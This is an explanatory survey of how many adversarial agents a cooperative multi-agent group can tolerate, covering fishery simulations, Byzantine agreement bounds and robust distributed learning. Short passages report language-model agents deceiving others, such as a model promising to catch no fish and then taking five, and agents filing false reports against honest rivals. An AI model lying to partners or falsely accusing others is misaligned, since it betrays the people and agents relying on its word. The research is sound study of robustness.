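# How many adversarial agents a cooperative multi-agent population can withstand

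## The question and its terms

A cooperative multi-agent population is a group of software agents that do better together when each contributes or shows restraint than when each takes what it can. Researchers in distributed computing, game theory, evolutionary modelling and machine learning have asked how many members of such a group can turn against the rest before the benefits of cooperation disappear. They use different words for the adversarial agents and often differ in what they want to protect.

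A shared fishery illustrates the problem. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and fish simultaneously, then see what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but a stock that falls below 5 tons never recovers. If four agents take 12 tons each, 52 remain and the lake refills, so they can continue indefinitely. If one instead secretly plans to take 30 tons a month while the others still take 12, the first month leaves 34 tons, which double to 68, and the second leaves 2, too few to recover. The overfisher ends up with 60 tons and the others with 24 each. If all four had kept to 12 tons a month, each would have caught 144 in a year. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha,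 Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that most GovSim runs collapsed early when one of four language-model agents was made uncooperative.

### The agents and their rewards

Some of the agents in this literature learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners in one environment. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that this makes learning harder, because each learner changes the problem the others face as it improves.

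Much depends on what the designers reward. Under a shared team reward, every agent receives the same number, typically the group's total, so no agent can gain while another loses. Under individual rewards, each agent receives only what it earns. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained the same algorithm both ways on a set of grid-world games. In Harvest: Open, where apples grow back only if the agents leave some unpicked, the return was 420 with a shared reward and 67 with individual rewards. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, the returns were 970 and 0. But a shared reward doesn't show which agents earned it, so an agent can stop contributing and the only sign is a lower score. The best result in Clean Up, 1,780, came from a mixture of shared and individual rewards.

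A language-model agent is instead a large language model, a program that generates text, with a goal written in ordinary language, such as "maximize engagement". Each round, it receives a description of what has happened and produces an action, and often messages to the other agents. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) represents the agent as a policy that draws each action from a probability distribution conditioned on the agent's past observations and actions. Such an agent usually adapts within a game through the text it carries forward, without retraining.

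The lake and the apple games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. The two-player version is the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent earns T by defecting against a cooperator, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S if it cooperates alone, with T > R > P > S. A further condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) distinguishes social dilemmas from coordination problems, where the agents share a goal and only have to work out how to reach it together. In a social dilemma, every member has a motive to turn on the group, which ordinary members lack in a pure coordination problem.

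### Four kinds of troublemaker

Go back to the four fishers at 12 tons each, and let one of them go wrong.

An agent may break down. If it stops fishing, the group loses 12 of its 48 tons a month and nothing else. Other malfunctions do more harm. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) train teams against an artificial opponent that chooses which teammate fails and when. The failed teammate then behaves either at random or in the worst way for the team. In this report, an *honest agent* is one that still follows its assigned policy or protocol, however badly it performs.

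A *defector* benefits itself at the group's expense. It need not lie or intend harm, and incentives can change its behavior. If the group charges a fine for each ton above 12 that exceeds the ton's value, a defector that understands the fine goes back to 12 tons.

A *committed agent*, called a zealot in the modelling literature, always takes the same action or promotes the same option, whatever the others do. Fines don't change its behaviour, but that behaviour is predictable. If it takes 30 tons every month, the other three can cut back to 6 each, and the lake still refills. A committed agent isn't necessarily hostile, since one that takes 12 tons every month regardless of the others is just as committed.

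A *Byzantine agent* may act or communicate in any way, including the way that harms the group most. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the name by imagining generals who try to agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". GovSim lets an agent request all the fish in the lake, so one Byzantine fisher is enough to end the fishing, whatever the group's size. It can take 12 tons a month until summer and then request everything, so the other fishers cannot protect the lake by cutting back.

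A Byzantine agent can imitate any of the other types, so a guarantee that holds against f Byzantine agents also holds against f defectors or f committed agents. The reverse is false. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) therefore sets separate limits for selfish and Byzantine users in a service where users store backup copies of one another's files. The service works with any number of selfish users, because the protocol makes compliance each user's best choice, but it tolerates at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine users. A classical design that treated every selfish act as a fault could guarantee nothing here, since all the users might be selfish. The model assumes that selfish users act separately, and it classes those who collude as Byzantine.

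Other papers draw these distinctions differently, which changes the numbers they report. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "Byzantine" both to an agent that breaks the protocol and to one that follows it but gives wrong answers, reasonably, because the recipients cannot tell the two apart. One of its test groups has seven agents, of which one is adversarial and two are merely weak, so the paper counts three as Byzantine. This report uses n for the number of agents, f for the number of adversarial ones and f/n for the *adversarial fraction*, which is one in seven for the same group.

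### Harmful actions and misleading messages

An agent can do damage through its actions, its messages or both. The two are easy to tell apart in the stag hunt, where hunters earn most if all of them go after the stag, but a hunter who expects the others not to join in can settle for a hare. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), the most disruptive agent announces "stag" every round but always hunts hare. Its announcement draws the others into a stag hunt, which fails because the agent doesn't take part.

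A lie can also leave the group unharmed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) includes a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, fishes a lake alongside two other agents. The model promised to catch 0 fish but took 5, reasoning that the others had caught nothing and that a total of 5 was safe because the lake's limit was 9.

Agents can also do harm through messages alone, without a harmful catch. Ye and Steinhardt let agents report rule-breakers and, in the simplest version, removed any agent that another reported. Badly behaved agents competing for customers or attention filed false reports against rule-abiding rivals.

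*Equivocation* means sending different messages to different recipients in the same round. For example, a fisher might tell one neighbor that the lake is full and another that it is nearly empty. The neighbors would then plan around conflicting beliefs about the lake, which a single public lie would not cause. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) allows Byzantine agents to equivocate and collude.

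How far a false number spreads depends on the *aggregation rule*, which is how an agent combines others' reports. Suppose nine agents report a stock of 60 tons and the tenth agent reports 1,000. The mean of the ten reports is 154 tons. The median is 60, and so is a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging.

### Welfare as a function of f

*Collective welfare* is the sum or average of the agents' payoffs. Guo and colleagues write R_c(l) and R_d(l) for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when l agents cooperate. With f defectors among n agents, total welfare is then

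$$W(f) = (n-f)\,R_c(n-f) + f\,R_d(n-f).$$

Dropping the second term leaves the welfare of the cooperators alone.

If honest agents always take 12 tons from the lake and defectors always take 14, regardless of what others do, we can check the resulting curve by hand.

| Defectors among four agents | First month's catch (tons) | Months of fishing | Total catch in a year (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 12 | 576 |
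| 1 | 50 | 12 | 600 |
| 2 | 52 | 5 | 248 |
| 3 | 54 | 4 | 206 |
| 4 | 56 | 4 | 184 |

The lone defector does no harm, and the year's total catch rises slightly, because the honest agents were leaving two tons a month that the lake could spare. A second defector pushes the catch past 50 tons, the most the lake can replace, and the year's total falls by more than half.

These curves come in three basic shapes. The first is a steady decline. If n workers each produce one unit independently and f of them stop, output is n − f. The second is a cliff, where welfare drops from nearly full to very little when one more agent turns. In a stag hunt that needs everyone, the cliff comes at the first defector. Harvest: Open comes close to this, because a single defector picks the last apple in a patch and the patch never regrows. The third shape is flat up to a limit, with no effect from the early defectors.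 Being flat at first doesn't determine what happens beyond the limit, but in the table a flat stretch ends in a cliff. Small changes to the setting can move the limit. In Harvest: Closed, which splits the apples between two rooms, Guo and colleagues found that it took more than one defector to hurt the others badly, since a lone defector who has stripped one room must still find the way into the other.

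*Collapse* means that welfare falls to about its level under universal defection, or that a shared resource is permanently lost. A gradual decline is not a collapse, even if the total loss is large.

### What a threshold protects, and for whom

A *tolerance threshold* is the largest fraction of adversarial agents at which a stated property of the group still holds, so its value depends on which property is chosen.

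Lamport and colleagues wanted all loyal generals to adopt the same plan, and they wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They did not try to formalize the second goal, which they found hard because it requires saying what a bad plan is. The classical rule that fewer than one third of the members may be faulty therefore protects *agreement*. Computer scientists usually divide such guarantees into *safety*, never deciding wrongly, and *liveness*, eventually deciding. For the replicated computer service that Castro and Liskov describe in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, safety means that replies are correct and liveness means that they arrive.

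A group can reach an agreement that ruins it. Four fishers who agree to take 20 tons each, and do so, empty the lake in two months. Protecting *learning* instead means that honest agents still reach accurate estimates or good policies when some of the reports they learn from are false. This does not prevent overfishing either, since all four fishers may know the exact size of the stock and still take too much. Protecting *welfare* means keeping payoffs high, which a group can do without any agreement if its members never speak and each takes 12 tons out of habit.

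The question must also specify what the adversaries do, because the threshold depends on it. In the lake example, with honest catches fixed at 12 tons, the threshold is one agent in four if defectors take 14 tons each, but zero if a defector takes 30.

A measure of welfare must also specify whose welfare counts. When three honest fishers cut back to 6 tons each to make room for a committed agent's 30, the group still lands 48 tons a month, but the honest agents' average catch has halved. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* averages payoffs over the non-Byzantine agents only, while Piatti and colleagues include every agent's catch and track inequality separately. Du and colleagues mention a stricter standard, the reward of the worst-off agent, which would also reflect the loss. For groups under attack, the honest agents' average is usually more informative than the total, which can hide a transfer from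 the honest agents to the attacker.

A single universal percentage is therefore unlikely. In the same lake, the answer depends on whether each defector takes two extra tons or eighteen. Some limits are minimum numbers of cooperators, which no single fraction can express. Clean Up needs at least three cooperators for any apples to grow, so on the same river a group of four could lose one member and a group of ten could lose seven. The value of f can also change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a fixed and known number of Byzantine agents, whereas in a deployed system one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others. A group that starts below its threshold may therefore exceed it later.

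## Proofs about agreement: why the classical limit is one third

The one-third rule comes from distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages. A common way to survive a broken computer is to run the same program on several and follow the majority of their outputs. That works only if the healthy computers start from the same input, and a faulty sensor may give one computer one reading and the next computer another. Lamport and colleagues recast the difficulty in their story of the Byzantine generals. A commander must send an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and any of the n generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

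- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The traitors correspond to Byzantine agents and the loyal generals to honest ones. Solving the problem for one commander is enough for a joint decision, because each general can take a turn as commander and send out his own observation. The loyal generals then all hold the same n values and can apply the same rule to them, such as a majority vote.

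In the basic version, the generals send "oral" messages, whose contents the sender fully controls. Every message sent arrives intact, and the recipient knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message was never sent. A traitor can therefore lie about anything, including what others told him, but he cannot alter a message between two other generals or pose as one of them.

### Three generals, one traitor

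Suppose the commander is loyal and sends "attack" to both lieutenants. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 now has "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. Since the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack.

Suppose the commander is the traitor instead. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully passes on what he received. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages as before, so he attacks here too. Lieutenant 2 has "retreat" from the commander and a report of "attack" from Lieutenant 1. He would have the same messages if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so he must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants end up obeying different orders. Further rounds of messages don't help, because a traitor who lies consistently keeps the situations indistinguishable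 to the loyal lieutenants.

Tossing coins helps only partly. Graham and Yao (1989), in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, proved that the best guaranteed chance of success for three generals is p = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, if the traitor can see the others' messages in each round before choosing his own. In the protocol that achieves this, Lieutenant 1 adopts the order he received with probability p and the opposite order otherwise, then tells Lieutenant 2 which he adopted. If that matches the order Lieutenant 2 received, Lieutenant 2 follows it. If it doesn't, he keeps the order he received with probability p and switches otherwise. A commander who sends conflicting orders splits the lieutenants only if both keep the orders they received, which happens with probability p². They therefore agree with probability 1 − p², which equals p.

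### Why a fourth general is enough

The algorithm OM(1) (for "oral message") always works with four generals and one traitor. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants. Each lieutenant relays what he received to the other two, then follows the majority of his three values. A missing message counts as "retreat". The table shows what happens when Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the commander orders an attack, and when the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 2.

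| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | From the commander | Relayed by the others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | attack |
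| Commander | 3 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | attack |

When the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants hold the same three values in different orders, so any majority rule gives them the same answer. Lieutenant 2 disobeys the order he received directly, which the conditions allow.

With more traitors, a lieutenant can relay different values to different colleagues, so the relayed messages need the same protection as the original order. The general algorithm, OM(f), is recursive: each lieutenant relays his value by acting as the commander in a run of OM(f − 1) among the remaining generals. If the original commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 traitors remain among the lieutenants, who number at least 3f, so the smaller run succeeds. If he is loyal, the loyal lieutenants outnumber the traitors, so the majority value is the order he sent. The algorithm takes f + 1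 rounds, and no algorithm can guarantee agreement in fewer.

The protocol also requires many messages. With ten generals and three traitors, the last round alone takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. With 31 generals and ten traitors, it takes about two quadrillion. Later protocols need far fewer, but Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) proved in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* that any protocol needs at least about f²/32 messages in the worst case, where f is the number of Byzantine agents, unless the agents could settle on a valid answer without communicating. For 3,333 Byzantine agents in a population of 10,000, that is roughly 347,000 messages for one decision.

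The three-general result also implies that no protocol works for a larger group if a third or more of its members are traitors. Suppose six generals had a protocol that tolerated two traitors. Three generals could then run it among themselves, each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the protocol would still work, which contradicts the three-general result. The same reasoning covers every group with n ≤ 3f. A group of n can therefore tolerate at most (n − 1)/3 Byzantine agents, rounded down, which is one in a group of four, five or six, two in a group of seven and 33 in a group of 100. The tolerated fraction in a small group can therefore be well below one third.

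Settling for approximate agreement doesn't raise the limit. If the loyal generals only had to attack within ten minutes of one another, a commander could use an attack time of 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". Each lieutenant could decode a time near either hour and ask the other lieutenant about any time in between. Three generals who could solve the approximate problem could therefore solve the exact one.

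### The ring argument

Lamport and colleagues told readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning like the three-general story, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) sets out a later argument that is short and rigorous. In this version of the problem, every agent starts with its own input, 0 or 1. The honest agents must all decide on the same value, and if they all start with the same input, they must decide on that input.

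Suppose that three programs, A, B and C, solve this problem even when one of the three agents is Byzantine. Make two copies of each program and connect the six in a ring:

$$A_0 - B_0 - C_0 - A_1 - B_1 - C_1 - (\text{back to } A_0)$$

The subscripts are the inputs. Each copy has one neighbor of each of the other two kinds, so it runs as it would in a group of three.

A single Byzantine C could produce everything A₀ and B₀ receive from the rest of the ring by simulating the other four programs, then answering B as C₀ would and A as C₁ would. A₀ and B₀ therefore behave like two honest agents facing one Byzantine agent, and since both have input 0, both decide 0. The same reasoning applied to B₀ and C₀ shows that C₀ decides 0, and applied to A₁ and B₁ it shows that A₁ decides 1. But C₀ and A₁ are also neighbors, and a Byzantine B could simulate the rest of the ring for them, so they have to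 agree. This contradicts their decisions of 0 and 1, so no such programs can exist. Putting f agents in the place of each program extends the proof to n = 3f.

To do this, the Byzantine C must equivocate, acting as C₀ toward one neighbor and as C₁ toward the other. It must also invent a history of messages from nonexistent copies of A and B.

### Who can talk to whom

All of this assumes that every agent can send messages directly to every other. When some messages must pass through intermediaries, the network's *connectivity* must also be at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network or leave a single agent.

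Suppose that only 2f intermediaries link a loyal commander to a distant lieutenant. If the commander orders an attack, f of them can turn traitor and act as though he had ordered a retreat. If he orders a retreat, the other f can act as though he had ordered an attack. In both cases the lieutenant hears "attack" from one half and "retreat" from the other, and cannot tell which half is lying. A construction like the ring, with eight agents instead of six, makes this argument rigorous. With connectivity 2f + 1, any two agents are linked by 2f + 1 routes that have no intermediaries in common. Traitors can corrupt at most f of those routes, so the recipient can trust the majority. Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, state that with private messages and known delays, consensus is possible exactly when n ≥ 3f + 1 and connectivity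 is at least 2f + 1.

In a sparse network, the connectivity limit is much stricter than one third. If each of 1,000 agents has four neighbors, removing one agent's neighbors isolates it, so connectivity is at most four and the group can tolerate at most one Byzantine agent. A ring of any size can tolerate none. These limits assume the worst case, in which Byzantine agents occupy the most damaging positions. Methods that filter out extreme reports need a different condition on the network, which Lee and colleagues apply to language-model agents.

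### Signatures and public channels

Cryptographic signatures prevent traitors from forging messages from others. In the three-generals example, a traitorous commander might sign an "attack" order for Lieutenant 1 and a "retreat" order for Lieutenant 2. When the lieutenants exchange these orders, each has two contradictory orders signed by the commander, which proves that he is the traitor. Both then apply the same fallback, such as retreating. If the commander is loyal, a traitorous lieutenant cannot produce a conflicting order with the commander's signature.

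With several traitors, a traitorous commander could secretly give an accomplice a second order, and the accomplice could show it to just one loyal lieutenant in the last round, too late to pass on. Lamport and colleagues prevent this, for any number of traitors, by having each lieutenant sign the orders he relays. An order that first arrives in the last round must carry the signatures of f lieutenants. Since the commander is himself one of the f traitors, at least one of those lieutenants is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else.

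That figure applies to delivering one member's order. Pooling everyone's observations is harder. Suppose five of ten agents observe that a lake is full and the other five that it is nearly empty. If the second five are Byzantine, the first five must decide "full", because all the honest agents observed it. If the first five are Byzantine, the others must decide "nearly empty". If all ten are honest, each agent sees the same messages as in one of those cases, so the two halves decide differently. Signatures don't help, because no one has to forge a message. Civit and colleagues call the version in which a unanimous honest view must prevail *strong consensus*. It requires the adversarial fraction to stay below one half, even with signatures.

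Banning equivocation has a similar effect. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, trace the one-third limit to equivocation and note that n > 2f is enough if every message goes out on a channel that everyone hears. Khan and colleagues find that even a local ban helps. If all of a sender's neighbors hear the same message, the required connectivity falls from 2f + 1 to 3f/2 (rounded down) + 1, provided that every agent has at least 2f neighbors.

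Their example is a ring of five agents with one traitor, where agreement can't be guaranteed if messages are private. Agent 1 sends a message to agent 4 by two routes, one through agents 2 and 3 and the other through agent 5. If agent 3 alters the message, agent 2 overhears it and reports the tampering to agent 1. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 3 tampered with the message or agent 2 accused it falsely. But one of them must be the traitor, so agent 5 is honest and agent 1 can trust whatever agent 4 sends through it.

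### When messages can be late

The results so far assume a known upper limit on how long a message can take, so silence after the deadline proves that the sender is faulty. Real networks often have no such limit. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studied the cases between these extremes, where a limit exists but the agents don't know it, or where a known limit starts to hold only at some unknown time. The table gives the group size needed to survive f faults in these cases and at both extremes. A crashed agent is one that follows its instructions until it stops.

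| Fault | Known limit on delay | Partial synchrony | No limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number of faults | n ≥ 2f + 1 | impossible even for f = 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number of faults (one sender's order) | n ≥ 3f + 1 | impossible even for f = 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 | impossible even for f = 1 |

The middle column follows from counting replies. An agent can't insist on more than n − f replies before it decides, because the other f may never arrive. Any two groups of n − f repliers have at least n − 2f members in common. If agents only crash, one common member prevents conflicting decisions, because it never supports both decisions, so n must be at least 2f + 1. Byzantine agents may support both, and all f of them may be in the overlap, so the overlap needs at least f + 1 members and n must be at least 3f + 1. Signatures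 would expose agents that support both decisions, but only once the two groups compare messages, and delays can postpone that until both groups have decided.

The same count shows that a group can trade safety against liveness. Suppose a decision requires approval from 80% of the members. Any two such majorities overlap in at least 60% of the group, so conflicting decisions require at least 60% of the members to be Byzantine. But any fraction over 20% can block every decision by staying silent. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, give the exact rule for services that keep a shared record of transactions. If the record stays consistent against any adversarial fraction below α, and the service keeps running against any fraction below β, then α + 2β can be at most 1, which gives a limit of one third when α and β are equal.

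Their main result concerns attackers above the limit. Contradictory signed messages prove at least a third of the members guilty, so the others can expel them and restart, as long as messages arrive within some known, possibly very long, time during the attack. An attacker with just under five-ninths of the members can then break consistency once but not twice. After losing three-ninths, it has less than two-ninths left in a group that has shrunk to six-ninths, so it controls less than a third of the remaining members. An attacker with just under two-thirds can break consistency twice but not three times. In these attacks the group loses some recent transactions, but the service recovers.

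If message delays have no limit, the tolerance is zero. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may crash, even when every message eventually arrives and no agent lies. They first show that some set of starting inputs leaves the outcome open. If every set fixed the outcome, then changing one agent's input at a time, from a set that leads to 0 to a set that leads to 1, would at some point change the decision. The sets just before and after that change differ in only one agent's input. If that agent crashes before sending anything, the other agents can't tell the two sets apart and must decide the same way in both, which contradicts the assumption that the sets lead to different decisions.

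If the outcome is still open, an unlucky order of message deliveries can keep it open forever. Harvard's course notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explain that the step that would settle the outcome always depends on which message one particular agent receives next. If that agent then goes silent, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow, or which message it received. They therefore can't safely decide without it or wait for it indefinitely.

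The impossibility result rules out a guarantee of reaching a decision (liveness), but a protocol can still avoid ever deciding wrongly. In the tests of language-model agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Byzantine members likewise did most of their damage by preventing a decision. Randomized protocols escape the impossibility because they can reach agreement with probability 1, although an endless run remains possible, as *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) explains.

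Unlimited delay also removes the benefit of public channels. *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019) shows this for approximate agreement, where the honest agents' answers must be close together and lie within the range of the honest inputs. Suppose that agent A has input 0, agent B has input 100 and agent C is silent. C may have crashed, so A and B have to settle without it. Their answers must be close, so at least one of them must answer something other than its own input. Suppose that B does. Now suppose instead that A is Byzantine but behaves as before, while C is honest, slow and has input 100. B sees the same messages and gives the same answer, which is now wrong because every honest input is 100. (If A is the one that departs from its input, the same argument works with B Byzantine and C's input 0.) Preventing equivocation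 doesn't help, because the Byzantine agent sends everyone the same messages.

In *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (2012), Clement, Junqueira and colleagues found that when messages can be delayed without limit, signatures and a ban on equivocation lower the requirement of 3f + 1 agents only when used together. With both in place, recipients can reject any message that the protocol could not have produced, so a Byzantine agent can do little more than a crashed one. Any protocol that survives f crashes can then be converted into one that survives f Byzantine agents in a group of the same size, which lowers the requirement for consensus to 2f + 1.

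### Agreement on a bad plan

Lamport and colleagues expected that a majority vote would also keep traitors from imposing a bad plan. They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither option could then be called bad. This reasoning is plausible for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but it fails in a social dilemma.

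Suppose seven fishers on the 100-ton lake vote on whether to catch a total of 50 or 80 tons a month. Of the five honest fishers, three vote for 50 and two for 80. The two Byzantine fishers also vote for 80, which wins by four to three. Seven is more than three times two, so the protocol works and all five honest fishers accept the same result. At 80 tons a month, the lake is empty in the second month. Strong consensus does not prevent this, because it applies only when the honest members are unanimous.

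The guarantee also covers only the decision, not what agents do afterward. This hardly matters for the replicated computers that motivated the problem, because a faulty machine's output is one wrong vote among several and users ignore it. On a lake, nothing similarly blocks a faulty agent's actions, so either Byzantine fisher could still have taken all the fish if the vote had gone the other way.

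A group with more than one third adversarial members does not necessarily do badly. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) proves that under partial synchrony with n ≤ 3f, the only solvable versions of the problem are those in which some decision is acceptable whatever the inputs. Agents can adopt such a decision in advance without exchanging messages, as when four fishers each have a standing quota of 12 tons. If two of the four are Byzantine, the two honest fishers still act alike, and what happens to the lake depends on how much the other two catch.

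## Proofs about learning: when agents learn from reports they cannot trust

Agents that only want to learn something can often withstand more liars than agents that must all reach the same decision. Suppose a newcomer to the lake asks five fishers how many tons it is safe to take. Three honest fishers answer 9, 10 and 11, and two liars answer 1,000. The median is 11, which is still sensible. If the fisher who said 11 had also lied and answered 1,000, the median would have been 1,000. The mean fails with just one liar, who can move it as far as he likes by reporting a large enough number.

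The median report stays between the lowest and highest honest reports as long as liars are a minority. If half the agents lie, every aggregation rule fails, because the newcomer can't tell which half is honest.

Two liars in five is 40%, more than the 3f + 1 bound allows for agreement. The newcomer can tolerate that many because his answer doesn't have to match anyone else's. If the liars say 1,000 to him and 0 to a second newcomer, the two medians are 11 and 9. Both are good estimates, but an agreement protocol would have to make them equal.

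The median also relies on the honest reports being close together. If the honest answers had been 2, 10 and 50, two liars could have pushed the median to 2 or to 50. Much of the theory of learning with Byzantine agents is about how far the tolerable fraction of adversaries drops below one half when honest agents have different information or goals.

### When honest agents hold different data

In distributed machine learning, many computers, called workers, train one model. Each worker has its own data and a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model fits that data. In each round, every worker sends a server its *gradient*, the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model's parameters a small step in the opposite direction. A Byzantine worker can send any gradient, so a robust server replaces the average with a statistic such as the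 trimmed mean. The natural aim is to minimize the average loss of the honest workers only.

Agents can reach that minimum exactly only if they have redundant information. Suppose four agents on the shore want to locate a buoy. Each reports the line along which it sees the buoy, but one of them lies. The three honest lines cross at the buoy. The liar's line can cross them elsewhere, but no more than two lines meet at any such point, so the point where three lines meet must be the buoy. With only three agents, one of them lying, two lines meet at every crossing point, and nobody can tell which point is the buoy.

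Gupta and Vaidya called the property that makes this work *2f-redundancy*. It requires that any n − 2f honest agents would find the same best answer as all the honest agents together, as *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) explains. The number is n − 2f because the server can look for an answer that suits n − f agents, but f of those may be lying, so the rest must be enough to determine the answer on their own. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) states that an exact solution is possible if and only if this condition holds.

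Two lines are enough to locate the buoy, so 100 agents with different lines of sight could withstand 49 liars. If finding the answer took the data of 60 honest agents, n − 2f would have to be at least 60, and the group could withstand only 20 liars. The condition holds trivially when all the agents draw their data from the same source, according to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021). With noisy measurements it rarely holds exactly. An approximate version requires the data of any n − 2f honest agents to give an answer within a distance ε of the right one, and it guarantees a nearly correct result.

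Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what disagreement among honest workers does to the limit itself. Write L_i for worker i's loss, L_H for the average loss of the honest workers and θ for the model's parameters. They assume that, for every θ,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

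The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. G bounds how much the honest workers still disagree at the best model, where their average gradient is zero. B bounds how fast the disagreement may grow as the model moves away from that point. Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

For example, suppose one parameter of an image model matters only for photographs taken at night, and only a share p of the honest workers have such photographs. Those workers have gradient θ for this parameter, and the others have gradient 0. The average gradient is pθ and the variance is p(1 − p)θ², so B² = (1 − p)/p.

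| Share of honest workers with night photographs | B² | Limit on the Byzantine fraction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1/2 |
| Half | 1 | 1/3 |
| One fifth | 4 | 1/6 |
| One tenth | 9 | 1/11 |

The same limits follow from counting workers. Byzantine workers can pretend to have night photographs that call for a very different setting. They are outnumbered only if there are fewer of them than the p(n − f) honest workers who really have some, which means f/n < p/(1 + p) = 1/(2 + B²). The proof by Allouah and colleagues has the same structure. For example, if three of ten workers pull the model toward one answer, three pull it toward another and four barely pull it either way, either group of three could be the Byzantine one. The one-third limit in the second row matches the one caused by equivocation only by coincidence, because the workers here send their gradients to one server and never have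 to agree among themselves.

Below the limit, the damage grows slowly at first and then steeply. Allouah and colleagues show that the error must be at least proportional to G²f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 100 workers and B = 1, the factor multiplying G² is 0.14 for 10 Byzantine workers, 3 for 30 and 33 for 33. With 34, the error has no bound. A robust version of gradient descent achieves errors of the same order, so the estimate is accurate up to a constant factor.

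The proof still describes a worst case, though. An actual attack may be much weaker than the one in the proof, and the honest workers' data may be arranged less unfavorably. In one test, the robust method still learned the task when seven honest workers each held a single, different data point and three Byzantine workers tried four well-known attacks.

### When agents only hear their neighbors

Without a server, agents have to pass information along a network, and a liar can again equivocate. LeBlanc and colleagues (2013) analyzed a simple rule for this setting called W-MSR, short for Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. Every agent holds a number, such as its estimate of the fish stock, and has a limit F on how many of its neighbors might be Byzantine. In each round, it does the following:

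1. It collects its neighbors' numbers.
2. Of the numbers higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It does the same with the F lowest of the numbers below its own.
4. It replaces its own number with a weighted average of that number and the ones that are left.

Suppose an agent holds 10, its neighbors report 9, 12, 14 and 1,000, and F = 1. The agent drops 1,000 and 9, then moves to 12, the equally weighted average of 10, 12 and 14.

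An agent keeps a Byzantine neighbor's number after trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. If the agent keeps a Byzantine number above its own, it must have discarded F numbers at least as high. At most F − 1 of those came from other Byzantine neighbors, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same argument applies to numbers below the agent's own. The honest agents therefore never leave the range of their starting values.

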